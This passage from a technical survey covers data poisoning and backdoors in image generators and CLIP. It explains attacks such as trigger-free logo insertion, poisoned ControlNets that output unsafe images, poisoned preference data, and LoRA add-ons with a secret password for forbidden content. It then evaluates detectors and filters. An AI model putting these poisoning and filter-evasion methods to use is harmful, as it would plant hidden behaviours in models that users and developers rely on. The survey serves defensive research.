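A company that wants free advertising needs its logo to appear when users type ordinary prompts. *Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) does this without a trigger. The researchers first fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in every picture they generated, even for prompts like "a cozy campfire scene".

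This works because, if an object is in most of the training images and no caption mentions it, the model lowers its training loss by predicting the object whatever the caption says.

To turn this into an attack, Jang and colleagues built a program that hides a logo in existing pictures without changing their captions. The program uses a copy of SDXL fine-tuned to draw the logo. It adds a little noise to a picture, then uses this model to remove the noise with the prompt "[V] logo pasted on it", where "[V]" is the logo's made-up name. After a few repeats, the logo tends to appear in a plausible place, such as on a shirt or a bag.

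These repeated edits also change other details. The program therefore locates the logo with an object detector, returns to the original picture and repaints only the area where the logo was found, using a second model to match the picture's colours and style. Finally, it enlarges the area and sharpens the logo's details. The program leaves pictures out of the poisoned set if this process fails on them, as it can with a plain snowfield.

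Jang and colleagues tested the attack with eight invented logos on 3,000 pictures made with Midjourney and on a set of 78 tarot cards. They fine-tuned SDXL on each dataset, generated 100 pictures with new prompts and counted how many contained the logo.

| Share of training images with the logo | Midjourney pictures | Tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.50% | 14.25% |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% |
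| 100% | 45.00% | 39.68% |

These rates come from an automatic logo detector. People who looked at images in which the detector had found a logo agreed with it 85% of the time, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

Altering 25% of the tarot card dataset takes only about 20 pictures, which anyone could make, but altering that share of a web-scale dataset is infeasible. The attack is realistic in the setting Jang and colleagues describe, sites where people share small datasets for fine-tuning. The attacker uploads an attractive collection that she has altered, and the victim trains on all of it. Reviewers who looked at the altered pictures one at a time rarely flagged them as manipulated, although they had been told that some were. GPT-4o rejected them only slightly more often than it rejected clean pictures.

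An attacker can alter far fewer training images if the logo only needs to appear in response to a trigger. In one variant, Jang and colleagues used backpacks as the trigger, putting the logo only on pictures of them. When they altered 150 of the 3,000 images (5%), the logo appeared in 48.5% of the pictures generated for that trigger, more than when they altered all 3,000 without a trigger. Adding "4K, high quality" to the captions of the altered pictures worked almost as well, at 45.5%. Many users add such phrases to every prompt, so this trigger would reach many people. When only 1% of the images were altered, the logo appeared in less than 10% of the pictures generated for either trigger.

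Other generators also learned to draw the logo. After training on the Midjourney set with all images altered, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew it in 28% of pictures and FLUX in 24%. Jang and colleagues warn against comparing rates between models, which differ in architecture and resolution, though the newest of the three was the least affected. A clean model also drew the logo after the team fine-tuned it on pictures from a poisoned one, so the poison can spread without the attacker's involvement.

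### Poisoned edge maps

In 2025 and 2026, researchers turned to attacks on the data and files that users add after the base model is finished. One target is ControlNet, an add-on network that lets a user guide a picture with another image, such as an edge map, which shows only outlines. Training a ControlNet leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) put a small company logo in the corner of some training images and recomputed the edge maps, which then showed the logo's outline. They paired these maps with a pornographic or otherwise unsafe picture. The trained ControlNet worked normally on clean edge maps but produced the unsafe picture when the map contained the logo, regardless of the prompt.

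The experiments used 1,000 training images from each of two datasets, ImageNet and a set of celebrity faces. With 10 poisoned pairs (1%), the attack succeeded on ImageNet 91% of the time with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 90% with Stable Diffusion 2. On the faces, the rates were 64% and 98%, so the paper's conclusion that 1% poison gives over 90% success is too broad. More poison didn't always help. On the faces, the success rate with Stable Diffusion 2 fell from 98% with 10 poisoned pairs to 74% with 50. Some of this variation is probably chance, because each setting had only one ControlNet and 100 test images.

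The training setup also favoured the attacker. Training ran for up to 100 passes and stopped early once the attack worked on every validation image. Lapid and Dubin write that the attacker controls only a small part of the data, but also that users will download finished ControlNets instead of training their own. An attacker who publishes the ControlNet herself could poison as much of the training data as she likes. She also has to get the logo into a user's guiding image, for instance by sharing ready-made images.

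### Poisoned preferences

BadReward, Duan and colleagues' attack on human ratings, also works through data alone. The attacker submits pairs of pictures in which the more attractive one contains a hidden perturbation. How the developer uses the ratings determines what the generator learns from these pairs.

One method first trains a reward model, which gives each picture a score *r* for a prompt *p*. For a preferred picture $x_w$ and a rejected one $x_l$, its loss is

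$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, x_w) - r(p, x_l)\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred picture's score rises above the other's. Suppose the prompt mentions a CEO and the perturbation makes the preferred picture resemble a bald man to the reward model's image encoder. The reward model learns to give bald CEOs higher scores. The generator then draws several pictures per prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The other method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the generator on the rated pairs.

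Duan and colleagues poisoned roughly 900 pairs, or 2% of a dataset with about 45,000 clean pairs. They tested six associations on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, using both training methods. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the planted feature appeared in 41% to 97% of pictures.

Both failures came from trying to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in anime style, where the rate was 16% with DPO and 2% with a reward model. The clean model had drawn no anime cats in 256 attempts, and a reward can't reinforce a picture that the generator never produces. This limits the reward-model attack to things the generator already draws sometimes.

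In a blind test with 120 pairs, people preferred the altered picture 92% of the time and flagged 1% as suspicious, so honest raters would probably give the attacker the labels she needs. She also has to know which image encoder the developer uses. She could plausibly find this out for open models, since many reward models are built on CLIP or a similar public encoder, but it would be harder for closed ones.

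Duan and colleagues report that BadReward beat the stronger of Nightshade and B² in 7 of 12 cases. The comparison favours BadReward because each case counts only the better of its two training methods. The result is good evidence that preference data is worth protecting, but not that preference data is a more dangerous target than captioned images.

### Shared plug-ins

An attacker who can get people to install her files doesn't need to influence anyone's training data. *Customization under Fire* describes PoisonLoRA, an attack through shared LoRA add-ons. The attacker makes a poisoned imitation of a popular LoRA and offers it for free.

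To link a general concept such as "sportswear" to a brand, an attacker generates fewer than 20 pictures with an existing LoRA, a small add-on that adapts an image generator. She adds the brand's logo to copies of these pictures and includes the word "sportswear" in their captions. She then trains her own version of the LoRA to imitate the original's style on normal prompts and to draw the logo when a prompt contains that word.

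To hide a forbidden function, she needs no pictures at all. She changes the weights that turn words into the keys and values of cross-attention, so that a secret password has the same effect as a word like "nude". For one such set of weights *W*, she minimises

$$\big\lVert c_s\,(W + \alpha\,\Delta\hat{W}) - c_t\,(W + \alpha\,\Delta W)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $c_s$ is the embedding of the password and $c_t$ is that of the forbidden word. Δ*W* is the original LoRA's change to the weights, $\Delta\hat{W}$ is the poisoned version of that change, and α is the strength at which the user applies the LoRA. A second term keeps the output for normal prompts the same. Only people who know the password can use the hidden function, so the attacker could sell it.

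Users often combine several LoRAs or apply them to a different base model, which can destroy a backdoor. To make the backdoor survive these changes, the researchers repeatedly shifted the LoRA's weights during training in the direction that weakened the attack most, then updated them so that the attack still worked after the shift. They report success rates near 100%, even after typical changes of base model and more than five rounds of merging. In a pilot, harmless-looking variants of popular LoRAs gained over 100 downloads and creations within a day. This supports the idea that strangers' files spread quickly, but the pilot did not measure how many poisoned ones are in circulation.

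### Logos that appear only after editing

Many people generate a picture with one model and edit it with another. In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) hid a logo in the generated picture by changing the colour values where the logo sat by 2 out of 256 levels, too little for people to see. When the hidden logo was the Mercedes-Benz star and someone asked an editing model to add a car, the car sometimes carried the star.

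In the simplest version of Sun and colleagues' attack, the attacker runs a free image service and adds the logo to every picture it returns. This involves no poisoning. The logo was visible in 52% of pictures edited with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 37% of those edited with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, compared with about 3% without the attack. The rates depend heavily on the request. With the Mercedes-Benz star, the attack on Gemini worked 45% of the time when users asked for a car, but 4% when they asked for a bag. For the main tests, Sun and colleagues chose requests that suited each logo, so the average across all user requests would be lower.

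In the version closer to poisoning, the attacker fine-tunes a generator to add the hidden logo to its pictures and then shares the model. This is difficult because a diffusion model tends to ignore a faint pattern or draw it in full view. Sun and colleagues first trained the model to produce plain backgrounds, on which the pattern survives editing better. They then trained it on a more strongly weighted version of the logo, which they gradually faded. On average, the logo appeared in 32% of the edited pictures. A victim would probably blame the company behind the editing model, even though that model was clean.

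### Comparing the attacks

The success rates below measure different things, from a near-copy of one picture to the presence of eyeglasses, so a higher number doesn't always mean a more dangerous attack. The training sets are also small. The largest with a reported success rate has about 60,000 images, and the attack on it worked about 1% of the time. None of these experiments shows that strangers can plant a logo or a copied work in a base model during web-scale training. The risk is better established for people who fine-tune on shared datasets or install shared files.

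| Attack | What the attacker controls | What sets it off | Poison tested | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, *Rickrolling the Artist*, BadT2I | Training or the text encoder | A pattern in the starting noise, or a character or word in the prompt | As much as she likes | No comparable rate |
| Pan and colleagues | Images and captions | A prompt for the poisoned class | Several rates | Wrong pictures, often with the patch |
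| Planted bias, as tested by Duan and colleagues | Fine-tuning pairs | A word such as "CEO" | Apparently 2% | 53–97% |
| SilentBadDiffusion (Wang and colleagues) | Fine-tuning pairs | A prompt that describes every part | 118 images, 0.2% to 2.3% | 1–25% |
| Silent Branding (Jang and colleagues) | A shared dataset | Nothing | 750 to 3,000 images, 25% to 100% | 11–45% |
| Silent Branding with a trigger | A shared dataset | "Backpack" | 150 images, 5% | 49% |
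| Poisoned ControlNet (Lapid and Dubin) | Training pairs or the finished add-on | A logo in the guiding image | 10 pairs, 1% | 64–98% |
| BadReward (Duan and colleagues) | Pictures submitted for rating | A word such as "CEO" | About 900 pairs, 2% | 2–97% |
| PoisonLoRA (*Customization under Fire*) | The finished plug-in | A general word or a password | Fewer than 20 generated pictures, or none | Near 100% |
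| Hidden logo for editing (Sun and colleagues) | The finished generator | A related editing request | As much as she likes | 32% |

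## Can poisoned samples be found before training?

Hashes only show whether a file has changed since the curator collected it. To find images altered earlier, a developer has to look for properties that poisoned pairs have and clean pairs usually lack. This works well for captions that don't match their images and for most triggers planted in CLIP's training data, but much less well for Nightshade's images, at least in the tests Shan and colleagues ran on their own tool.

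### What the filters look for

The most common filter, used by LAION's curators, discards pairs with a low CLIP similarity between image and caption. When Shan and colleagues set the threshold to flag 10% of clean pairs, the filter caught 89% of plain dirty-label poison but only 47% of Nightshade samples. Nightshade's perturbations target the generator's image encoder, so CLIP still mostly represents a perturbed dog image as a dog, which matches its caption.

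Another way to find poisoned samples is to run a clean model over the new data and discard the pairs with the highest training loss. If a caption describes a dog but the latent resembles a cat's, the model makes a large error when it estimates the noise. This also caught 47% of the Nightshade samples. Many harmless web pairs have a high loss too, because their captions describe little of the picture.

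An attacker who poisons "dog" also adds captions about dogs, so a developer can count how often each subject appears and look for sudden increases. In an update of 100,000 randomly chosen image-caption pairs, about 160 relate to an average concept. Adding 50 Nightshade samples would raise that to 210, an increase that chance alone would rarely cause. But Shan and colleagues point out that the check requires a stable mix of subjects, which newly collected data doesn't have. A popular film about dragons could raise the count for "dragon" by far more than an attacker would.

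The gradient of an image-caption pair measures its effect on the model more directly, because it gives the direction in which training on that pair would change the weights. Nightshade's samples all push the weights towards the same wrong subject, so their gradients might stand out from those of clean dog pictures. In the tests, a search for outlying gradients caught less than 32% of the poisoned samples.

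Recaptioning, which helps against false captions, lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 6%. The captioning model still generated a caption about a dog for the altered dog photo, and the attack relies on that caption.

### What a filter throws away

Suppose a developer updates a generator on 100,000 pairs, of which 300 (0.3%) are Nightshade samples. A filter with a true positive rate of 47% and a false positive rate of 10% removes 141 of the poisoned pairs and about 9,970 clean ones, so only 1.4% of what it removes is poison. It misses the other 159 poisoned pairs, about three times the 50 that were enough in most of the attacks on a single word.

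Shan and colleagues report a much higher precision for their filters, between 63% and 73%. The difference comes from the share of poison in the test set, π, because

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With rates of 47% and 10%, a precision of 63% requires a test set that is about 27% poison, and a precision of 73% requires about 37%. Such a test set is fine for comparing filters with each other, but the precision measured on it says nothing about a web crawl in which one pair in a thousand or a million is poisoned.

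The poisoned samples a filter misses are probably a bigger problem than the clean pairs it discards, which a developer can usually spare. But a loss filter might do more harm than its false positive rate suggests, because unusual pictures tend to have a high loss and a generator may need them to learn rare subjects.

A developer could do better by combining filters. In the example above, 300 poisoned and about 160 clean pairs relate to dogs. If a frequency check singled out "dog", the developer could apply the mismatch filter only to these 460 pairs, which would remove the same 141 poisoned pairs but only about 16 clean ones. Dropping all 460 would be simpler still, and the update would lose only about 160 clean pairs showing something the base model can already generate. These figures are calculated rather than measured in an experiment, and they depend on the frequency check picking the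 right word.

### Isolated samples in CLIP's training data

Backdoors in CLIP are easier to find. Huang and colleagues noticed that a trained CLIP model places images with the same trigger close together and far from other images, because the trigger affects their position more than the content of the photos does.

Their detector uses this. The developer first trains a CLIP model on the whole untrusted dataset, poison included, then compares each image's embedding with those of a random batch of images and captions. If 0.01% of the dataset is poisoned, a poisoned pair has a 90% chance of being the only one in a batch of 1,024 pairs. In that case, the other images with the trigger are outside the batch, so the poisoned image's nearest neighbours in the batch are clean samples, which are far away. A clean dog photo usually has other animal photos nearby.

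The simplest score is the distance from an image to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, written *k*-dist. Some clean images also lie in thinly populated regions, however, so a large distance isn't always suspicious. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) corrects for this by comparing the image's distance with those of its neighbours:

$$\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in NN_k(q)} \frac{k\text{-dist}(q)}{k\text{-dist}(o)}$$

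Here *q* is the image under examination and $NN_k(q)$ is the set of its *k* nearest neighbours. Take *k* = 2 and an image whose second-nearest neighbour is 0.6 away. If its two neighbours have distances of 0.2 and 0.3 to their own second-nearest neighbours, the score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.2} + \frac{0.6}{0.3}\right) = 2.5$$

An image with a distance of 0.25 and the same two neighbours would score about 1.04. A score near 1 means the image is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a score well above 1 marks it as an outlier. Huang and colleagues used *k* = 16 and batches of 2,048.

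### How well the isolation test works

The table shows how many clean pairs SLOF flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the poisoned pairs. The training set was again the 2.3 million pairs from CC3M, and the image encoder was either a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer.

| Attack | Poisoned pairs | Clean pairs flagged, ResNet-50 | Clean pairs flagged, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
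| Checkerboard patch | 230 (0.01%); 2,300 (0.1%) for the transformer | 0.25% | 22.9% |
| Patch, clean-label | 1,600 (0.07%) | 11.2% | 79.1% |
| Photo filter | 2,300 (0.1%) | 0.27% | 12.8% |
| Slight warping | 2,300 (0.1%) | 0.30% | 22.1% |
| Faint overlay | 2,300 (0.1%) | 0.03% | 62.7% |
| Periodic pattern | 2,300 (0.1%) | 0.04% | 13.0% |
| Three triggers, one target class | 2,300 (0.1%) | 0.21% | 21.6% |
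| Three triggers, several target classes | 2,300 (0.1%) | 4.4% | 56.1% |
| One chosen photo, no trigger | 230 (0.01%) | 0.06% | 5.7% |

With ResNet-50, the test works very well on everything except clean-label poison and, to a lesser extent, several triggers with different targets. Even so, when poison is rare, most flagged pairs are clean. For the patch, the test would flag about 220 poisoned pairs and 5,750 clean ones, a precision of about 4%.

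The vision transformer gives much worse results. With this encoder, the plain *k*-dist score works better on some triggers, flagging only 0.07% of clean pairs for the faint overlay and 6.2% for the patch, but it also fails on clean-label poison. Huang and colleagues recommend cleaning the dataset with a ResNet-50 and then training any encoder on what remains.

For the patch, SLOF scored a poisoned pair higher than a clean one at least 99.8% of the time at every poisoning rate tested from 0.01% to 5% (about 115,000 pairs). At 10%, this dropped to 63%, not much better than guessing, but increasing *k* from 16 to 256 raised it to 99.99%.

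They attribute the drop to batches containing so many poisoned samples that these become each other's neighbours and no longer look isolated. This can't be the whole explanation, because at 5% a batch of 2,048 already contains about 100 poisoned samples and detection still works. A 10% rate is unrealistic for a web crawl but plausible for a small fine-tuning dataset, so the choice of *k* would matter there.

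Huang and colleagues tested whether removing suspected poison makes a model safe. They removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on DAO, a refinement of SLOF that accounts for the number of dimensions in which nearby data varies, and trained new ResNet-50 models on the rest. The attacks' success rate fell from 100% to zero for the patch and the single photo, and from 95% to zero for clean-label poison. It was still 9.6% for the photo filter and 15% for three triggers with several targets, though the paper describes it as only slightly above 1%. Adding a training objective that compares images with each other brought both rates below 0.5%.

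Removing a tenth of the data hardly changed accuracy on clean images, partly because many of the removed pairs were junk, such as placeholder pictures with the text "this image is no longer available". But the models reached only about 17% accuracy on ImageNet before any filtering, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy a much stronger model would lose with the same filter.

The results also vary with the dataset. SLOF still ranked poisoned pairs above clean ones more than 99% of the time for most triggers on CC12M (a larger collection of web images) and RedCaps (a set of images from Reddit). For clean-label poison, the figure fell from 97% on CC3M to about 90% on both of these datasets.

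Scoring the 2.3 million pairs took 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 graphics cards. Training the model that supplies the embeddings takes about another 100 GPU-hours, and training the final model on the cleaned data takes about as long. So the method finds poison before the final training run, but only after a first run on the poisoned data. A developer may not be able to skip that first run by using somebody else's clean CLIP model, because a model that has never learned the trigger is less likely to group the images that carry it.

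### Why detectors for labelled data fail on CLIP

Most backdoor detectors developed for supervised classifiers use the class labels. Spectral signatures, for instance, takes all the images with one label, such as "dog", finds the direction in which their features vary most, and removes the images that lie furthest along it. Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and treats a suspiciously small, separate group as poison. Both methods assume that the poisoned images share a label with many clean ones, so the poisoned images stand out.

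CLIP's training data has no such classes. Each caption can be different, and a caption about a dog on a sofa could belong with dogs, with furniture or with neither. A developer could group captions by keyword, but she would have to guess which word the attacker chose, and a caption usually contains several candidates. Poisoning rates are also usually low, and a few hundred samples in millions have little effect on the overall pattern of the features. Huang and colleagues therefore didn't test these two methods and compared their detector only with methods that can run without labels.

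Anti-Backdoor Learning, one of the methods tested, flags the samples with the lowest training loss, because a supervised classifier learns the shortcut from trigger to label very quickly. On CLIP, it ranked samples poisoned with a patch above clean ones only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The loss of a pair in CLIP training is a noisy signal because it also depends on the other pairs in the batch.

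Cognitive Distillation, which searches for the smallest part of an image that produces the same output, did well on most dirty-label triggers with ResNet-50. But it was no better than chance on clean-label poison, and it took 11.2 hours.

### A backdoor that nobody seems to have planted

When Huang and colleagues ran their detector on CC3M without adding any poison, some of the most isolated images were similar pictures with the same caption, "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of them, or about 0.03% of the dataset. That is more than twice the 300 patch images that Carlini and Terzis needed for their backdoor.

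The team suspected that these pictures act as an accidental trigger. To test this, they searched for a small pattern that would make a CLIP model match any photo to the birthday cake caption. The pattern they recovered from their own model worked on 92% of ImageNet photos. A pattern recovered from a published OpenCLIP model trained on CC12M worked on 99%. When they repeated the search twice with the caption "a photo of great white shark", the patterns worked on only 45% and 13%.

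This comparison is suggestive but not quite fair. The search for the cake pattern began with a real picture from the dataset, while the search for the shark pattern began with random values. A pattern that looks like a birthday cake should also make any good CLIP model respond to a caption about birthday cakes, even one without a backdoor. A better control would be to retrain the model without the 798 pairs and see whether the same pattern still works.

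The case shows that a detector can find repeated, odd material in a dataset that people had used for years, whether or not that material counts as a true backdoor. It also shows that an isolated group of images isn't proof of an attack.

### Replacing captions instead of deleting pairs

Some defences limit how a suspicious pair is used instead of deleting it. SafeCLIP sorts the data into a safe and a risky set during training, and uses captions only from the safe set. In *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) object that this wastes a lot of data, because SafeCLIP puts more than 70% of the clean pairs in the risky set at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

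Their own method, OTCCLIP, gives each image a new caption from a pool of 10,000 recent ones. To measure the fit, it divides the image into patches and the caption into tokens, and gives each combination of patch *u* and token *v* a cost $C_{uv}$ that is low when the two are similar. It then looks for the cheapest way to distribute the weight of all patches over all tokens:

$$\min_{T}\ \sum_{u,v} T_{uv}\, C_{uv}$$

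$T_{uv}$ is the weight moved from patch *u* to token *v*. (The full formula adds a term that speeds up the calculation.) The image gets the caption with the lowest total cost, so a dog photo with a false caption about basketball should get one about a dog instead. Comparing parts rather than whole embeddings makes a few misleading details less likely to determine the match.

On 1 million pairs from CC3M, this cut the success rate of attacks on a single photo from 94% to zero, and of attacks using a faint overlay from 99% to 0.3%. The single-photo rates are all multiples of 6.25%, which suggests Zhang and colleagues attacked only 16 photos per dataset. Average accuracy on ten sets of clean images rose slightly.

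The evidence on SafeCLIP is contradictory. Zhang and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of single-photo attacks on the same million pairs to 6%, but Huang and colleagues found that the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. The two teams used different numbers of clean and poisoned pairs, and their results don't show which difference matters.

Borrowed captions are less suitable for image generators, which need text that describes the particular picture. Recaptioning meets that need better.

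### Detectors for image generators

Few detectors examine individual training pairs for diffusion models. Much of the recent work looks for backdoors in finished models instead, as *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) does. TellTale, described in Security Boulevard's *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data* (2026), examines training samples by tracking how a model's response to each one changes during training. Its summary mentions images, audio, text and regression, but not image generators. LightShed learns to recognise protective perturbations from pairs of clean and altered images, which anyone can make with the public tools, according to *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026).

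The most relevant test is by Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What's Pulling the Strings*. Their detector, ConceptLens, uses ALBEF, a model trained on 14 million images with captions. ConceptLens measures how similar the image and caption are overall, how confidently ALBEF can fill in a word that has been hidden from the caption, and which parts of the image that word relates to. It combines these measurements into a list of numbers *x* and computes how far the pair lies from typical clean ones:

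$$D_M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the average for clean pairs, and Σ describes how much the measurements vary and how they depend on each other. A deviation counts for more if clean pairs vary little in that direction.

The test used 500 dog pictures, all captioned "a photo of a dog", and two attacks intended for Stable Diffusion 1.4, Nightshade and Object-Backdoor. Object-Backdoor adds a trigger to the caption and replaces "dog" with "cat", which makes it dirty-label poison. The table gives the share of poison that each method caught, with the false positive rate in brackets.

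| Method | Nightshade | Object-Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity of image and caption | 89% (19%) | 77% (19%) |
| Training loss | 16% (11%) | 18% (11%) |
| Comparison with a picture generated from the caption | 100% (16%) | 26% (16%) |
| ConceptLens | 100% (0.4%) | 100% (0.4%) |

If these rates held for the earlier example of 300 Nightshade samples among 100,000 pairs, ConceptLens would remove all 300 and about 400 clean pairs. It would far outperform the filters that Shan and colleagues tested.

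There is good reason to doubt that these rates would hold on a web crawl. The detector learned what clean pairs look like from the original versions of the dataset, which contained a single subject. A web crawl contains thousands of subjects, so its clean pairs vary much more and poisoned ones would be harder to distinguish. The developer would also need clean examples for reference. The false positive rate of 0.4% corresponds to two pictures in 500, which is too few for a precise estimate.

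The two papers also report different results for the simple filters. In the test by Chang and colleagues, CLIP similarity caught 89% of the Nightshade samples, almost twice as many as in Shan and colleagues' test, but with about twice as many false alarms. The loss filter was barely better than chance. The narrow dataset may explain why CLIP similarity caught more. When every clean pair shows a dog and has the same caption, the clean pairs' similarity scores lie close together, so even a small shift caused by a perturbation stands out. The difference in the loss filter's results is harder to explain. Until someone runs all the filters on the same large and varied dataset, no single figure for how much Nightshade poison a filter catches is reliable.

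The comparison with a generated picture deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It works in Stable Diffusion's feature space, where the altered dog photo has to resemble a cat for the attack to succeed. An attacker can hide the perturbation from CLIP, but hiding it from the encoder she wants to mislead would weaken the poison. The method caught every Nightshade sample, though its false positive rate of 16% is high. It also missed most of the plain mismatches, so a developer would need a CLIP filter as well.

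### Attackers who know the filter

An attacker can easily prepare for a filter that relies on a public model by optimising her images against the same model, as Wu and colleagues did with the CLIP filter. They expect attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, making training data worse and generators more expensive to develop, even when the defences work.

The isolation test should be harder to evade, since it uses a model that the developer trains on data the attacker can't fully see. Huang and colleagues tested it against an attacker with far more power than a data poisoner has, who controls the training and adds the poisoned samples' SLOF score to the loss to make them look less isolated. Detection improved slightly, and SLOF ranked every poisoned pair above every clean one. The team's explanation is that training can hide a sample only among one particular set of neighbours,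 while the detector draws new ones at random.

This is encouraging, but it's a test of one strategy with one trigger. A real attacker can't change the loss, but she can choose her images. She might use an everyday object, such as a pair of sunglasses, as the trigger, so that many clean pictures lie close to the poisoned ones. The study tested no triggers of this kind. The clean-label results show that poison is harder to find when its captions are varied and accurate, though such poison also rarely worked on the vision transformer.

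Hidden advertising is the hardest kind of poisoning to detect. Chang and colleagues poisoned a generator so that it drew Pepsi when the prompt mentioned cola, and ConceptLens couldn't filter out the training pairs. A photo of a Pepsi bottle with a caption about cola is an accurate pair, and thousands of unpoisoned pairs look just like it. The poisoning is noticeable only across the whole collection, where one brand appears too often.

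Even that may not reveal an attack. Chang and colleagues checked 79,200 pictures of everyday objects from nine generators, and many showed logos although nobody is known to have poisoned the models. For nearly every object that had logos, a single brand accounted for more than 73% of them, often far above its market share. A developer who found one brand dominating the training pictures of cola could not easily tell whether an advertiser had planted them or the web simply contains many pictures of that brand.

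## Can a poisoned model be recognised and repaired after training?

Someone who downloads an image generator gets its weights but not its training data, so she can't search that data for poisoned pairs. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, a 2026 paper on detecting triggers, she can inspect the model's internal calculations and has a small set of prompts known to be harmless, but she doesn't know whether the model has a trigger or what the trigger does.

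Most detectors for already trained models check prompts one at a time while the model is in use. They can flag a prompt that seems to contain a trigger, but they can't certify that the model is clean, because they can't detect a trigger until someone types it.

### Reading the attention maps

A diffusion model with cross-attention computes a map for every word of a prompt, showing where in the picture that word has influence. In *T2IShield*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) noticed that a trigger word makes the other words' maps resemble its own. Suppose a generator draws the attacker's picture whenever a prompt contains "latte". Given the prompt "a latte beside an old lighthouse", it draws no lighthouse, so the map for "lighthouse" takes on much the same shape as the map for "latte".

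The simpler of their two tests measures how much the maps differ from each other:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lVert M_i - \bar{M}\rVert$$

Here $M_i$ is the map for word *i*, averaged over all denoising steps, and $\bar{M}$ is the average of all *L* maps. The test flags a prompt if *F* is below 2.5. The other test measures which features of the maps vary together, and must be trained on examples of clean and triggered prompts to tell them apart.

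The team tried both tests on two attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, *Rickrolling the Artist* and Villan Diffusion, which trains a LoRA with an altered loss. The simple test caught 98% of the triggered prompts for the first attack and 96% for the second, with a precision of 93% and 66%. If half the prompts in each test were clean, it wrongly flagged about 8% and 49% of the clean ones. The other test caught 86% and 95% of the triggered prompts, with false alarm rates of about 3% and 23%. Either test adds only about a hundredth of a second to generating a picture.

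Averaging the maps over all steps hides how they change. The same team's next detector, presented by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, follows the marker that the text encoder puts at the end of every prompt, which carries a summary of the whole text. With a clean prompt, attention soon moves from this marker to the individual words, so the marker's map changes faster than theirs. With a triggered prompt it changes more slowly. The basic score is

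$$D = \sum_{j=t}^{t+s}\left[\lVert M_L^{j+1}-M_L^{j}\rVert - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\lVert M_i^{j+1}-M_i^{j}\rVert\right]$$

where *j* counts the denoising steps and *L* is now the end marker. A low score is suspicious. The detector needs only the first five of 50 steps, so it takes 0.32 seconds and can stop the model before there is a picture. T2IShield has to wait for the whole picture, which took 3.2 seconds on the same graphics card. A more elaborate version also models how the maps influence each other and takes 0.41 seconds.

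The table shows how often each detector gave a triggered prompt a more suspicious score than a clean one, so random guessing would score 50%. The results are for the simple T2IShield test and the elaborate version of the new detector. UFID is a prompt-screening method described below.

| Attack | How the attacker plants it | T2IShield | UFID | Dynamic Attention Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rickrolling the Artist* | Retrains the text encoder | 99.98% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
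| Villan Diffusion | Trains a LoRA with an altered loss | 88.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| IBA (sentence structure as trigger) | Retrains the text encoder | 94.1% | 65.6% | 97.5% |
| EvilEdit | Edits the weights directly | 57.1% | 53.1% | 80.2% |
| BadT2I | Poisoned pairs and an extra loss term | 59.9% | 70.1% | 61.3% |

None of the five attacks works through data alone. BadT2I comes closest, and it is the one that Dynamic Attention Analysis detects worst. The high detection scores therefore mostly apply to attackers who controlled the training, which is a realistic threat to people who download models. They are weak evidence that the method can detect poisoning in a model that an honest developer trained on poisoned web data.

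A detector can also rank prompts well but still miss most attacks. T2IShield ranked IBA's prompts correctly 94% of the time, but at its usual threshold it caught fewer than 1% of them. Users can't adjust the threshold for an attack they don't know about.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector by changing EvilEdit so that it left the end marker alone. The score of the more elaborate version of the detector fell only from 86% to 83%, while the attack's success rate dropped from 80% to 56%. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one evasion strategy.

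### Learning what normal looks like

In *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a detector on harmless prompts, so they don't have to guess how a trigger affects the model's internals. They run these prompts through the model and record a short summary of the attention maps, the latent and the estimated noise at each denoising step. A small network learns to predict the next summary from the current one. For each new prompt, the detector divides part of the denoising process into short windows and flags the prompt if the average prediction error in any window is unusually large.

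On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the detector classified 97% to 99% of prompts correctly for five attacks, including 99% for BadT2I. Half the prompts were clean, so at 99% accuracy it wrongly flagged at most 2% of the clean ones. On the transformer-based Stable Diffusion 3.5, its accuracy against *Rickrolling the Artist* was 91%.

These are the best results so far, but another group needs to check them. The attention maps, latent and noise gave only 59% to 64% accuracy separately, and 99% together. The paper also reports 85% accuracy for T2IShield on BadT2I, whereas T2IShield's creators, Wang, Zhang and colleagues, found a ranking barely better than chance. The choice of clean prompts may explain part of the difference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made theirs by deleting the trigger from the poisoned prompts, so the two sets were otherwise identical.

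### Changing the prompt

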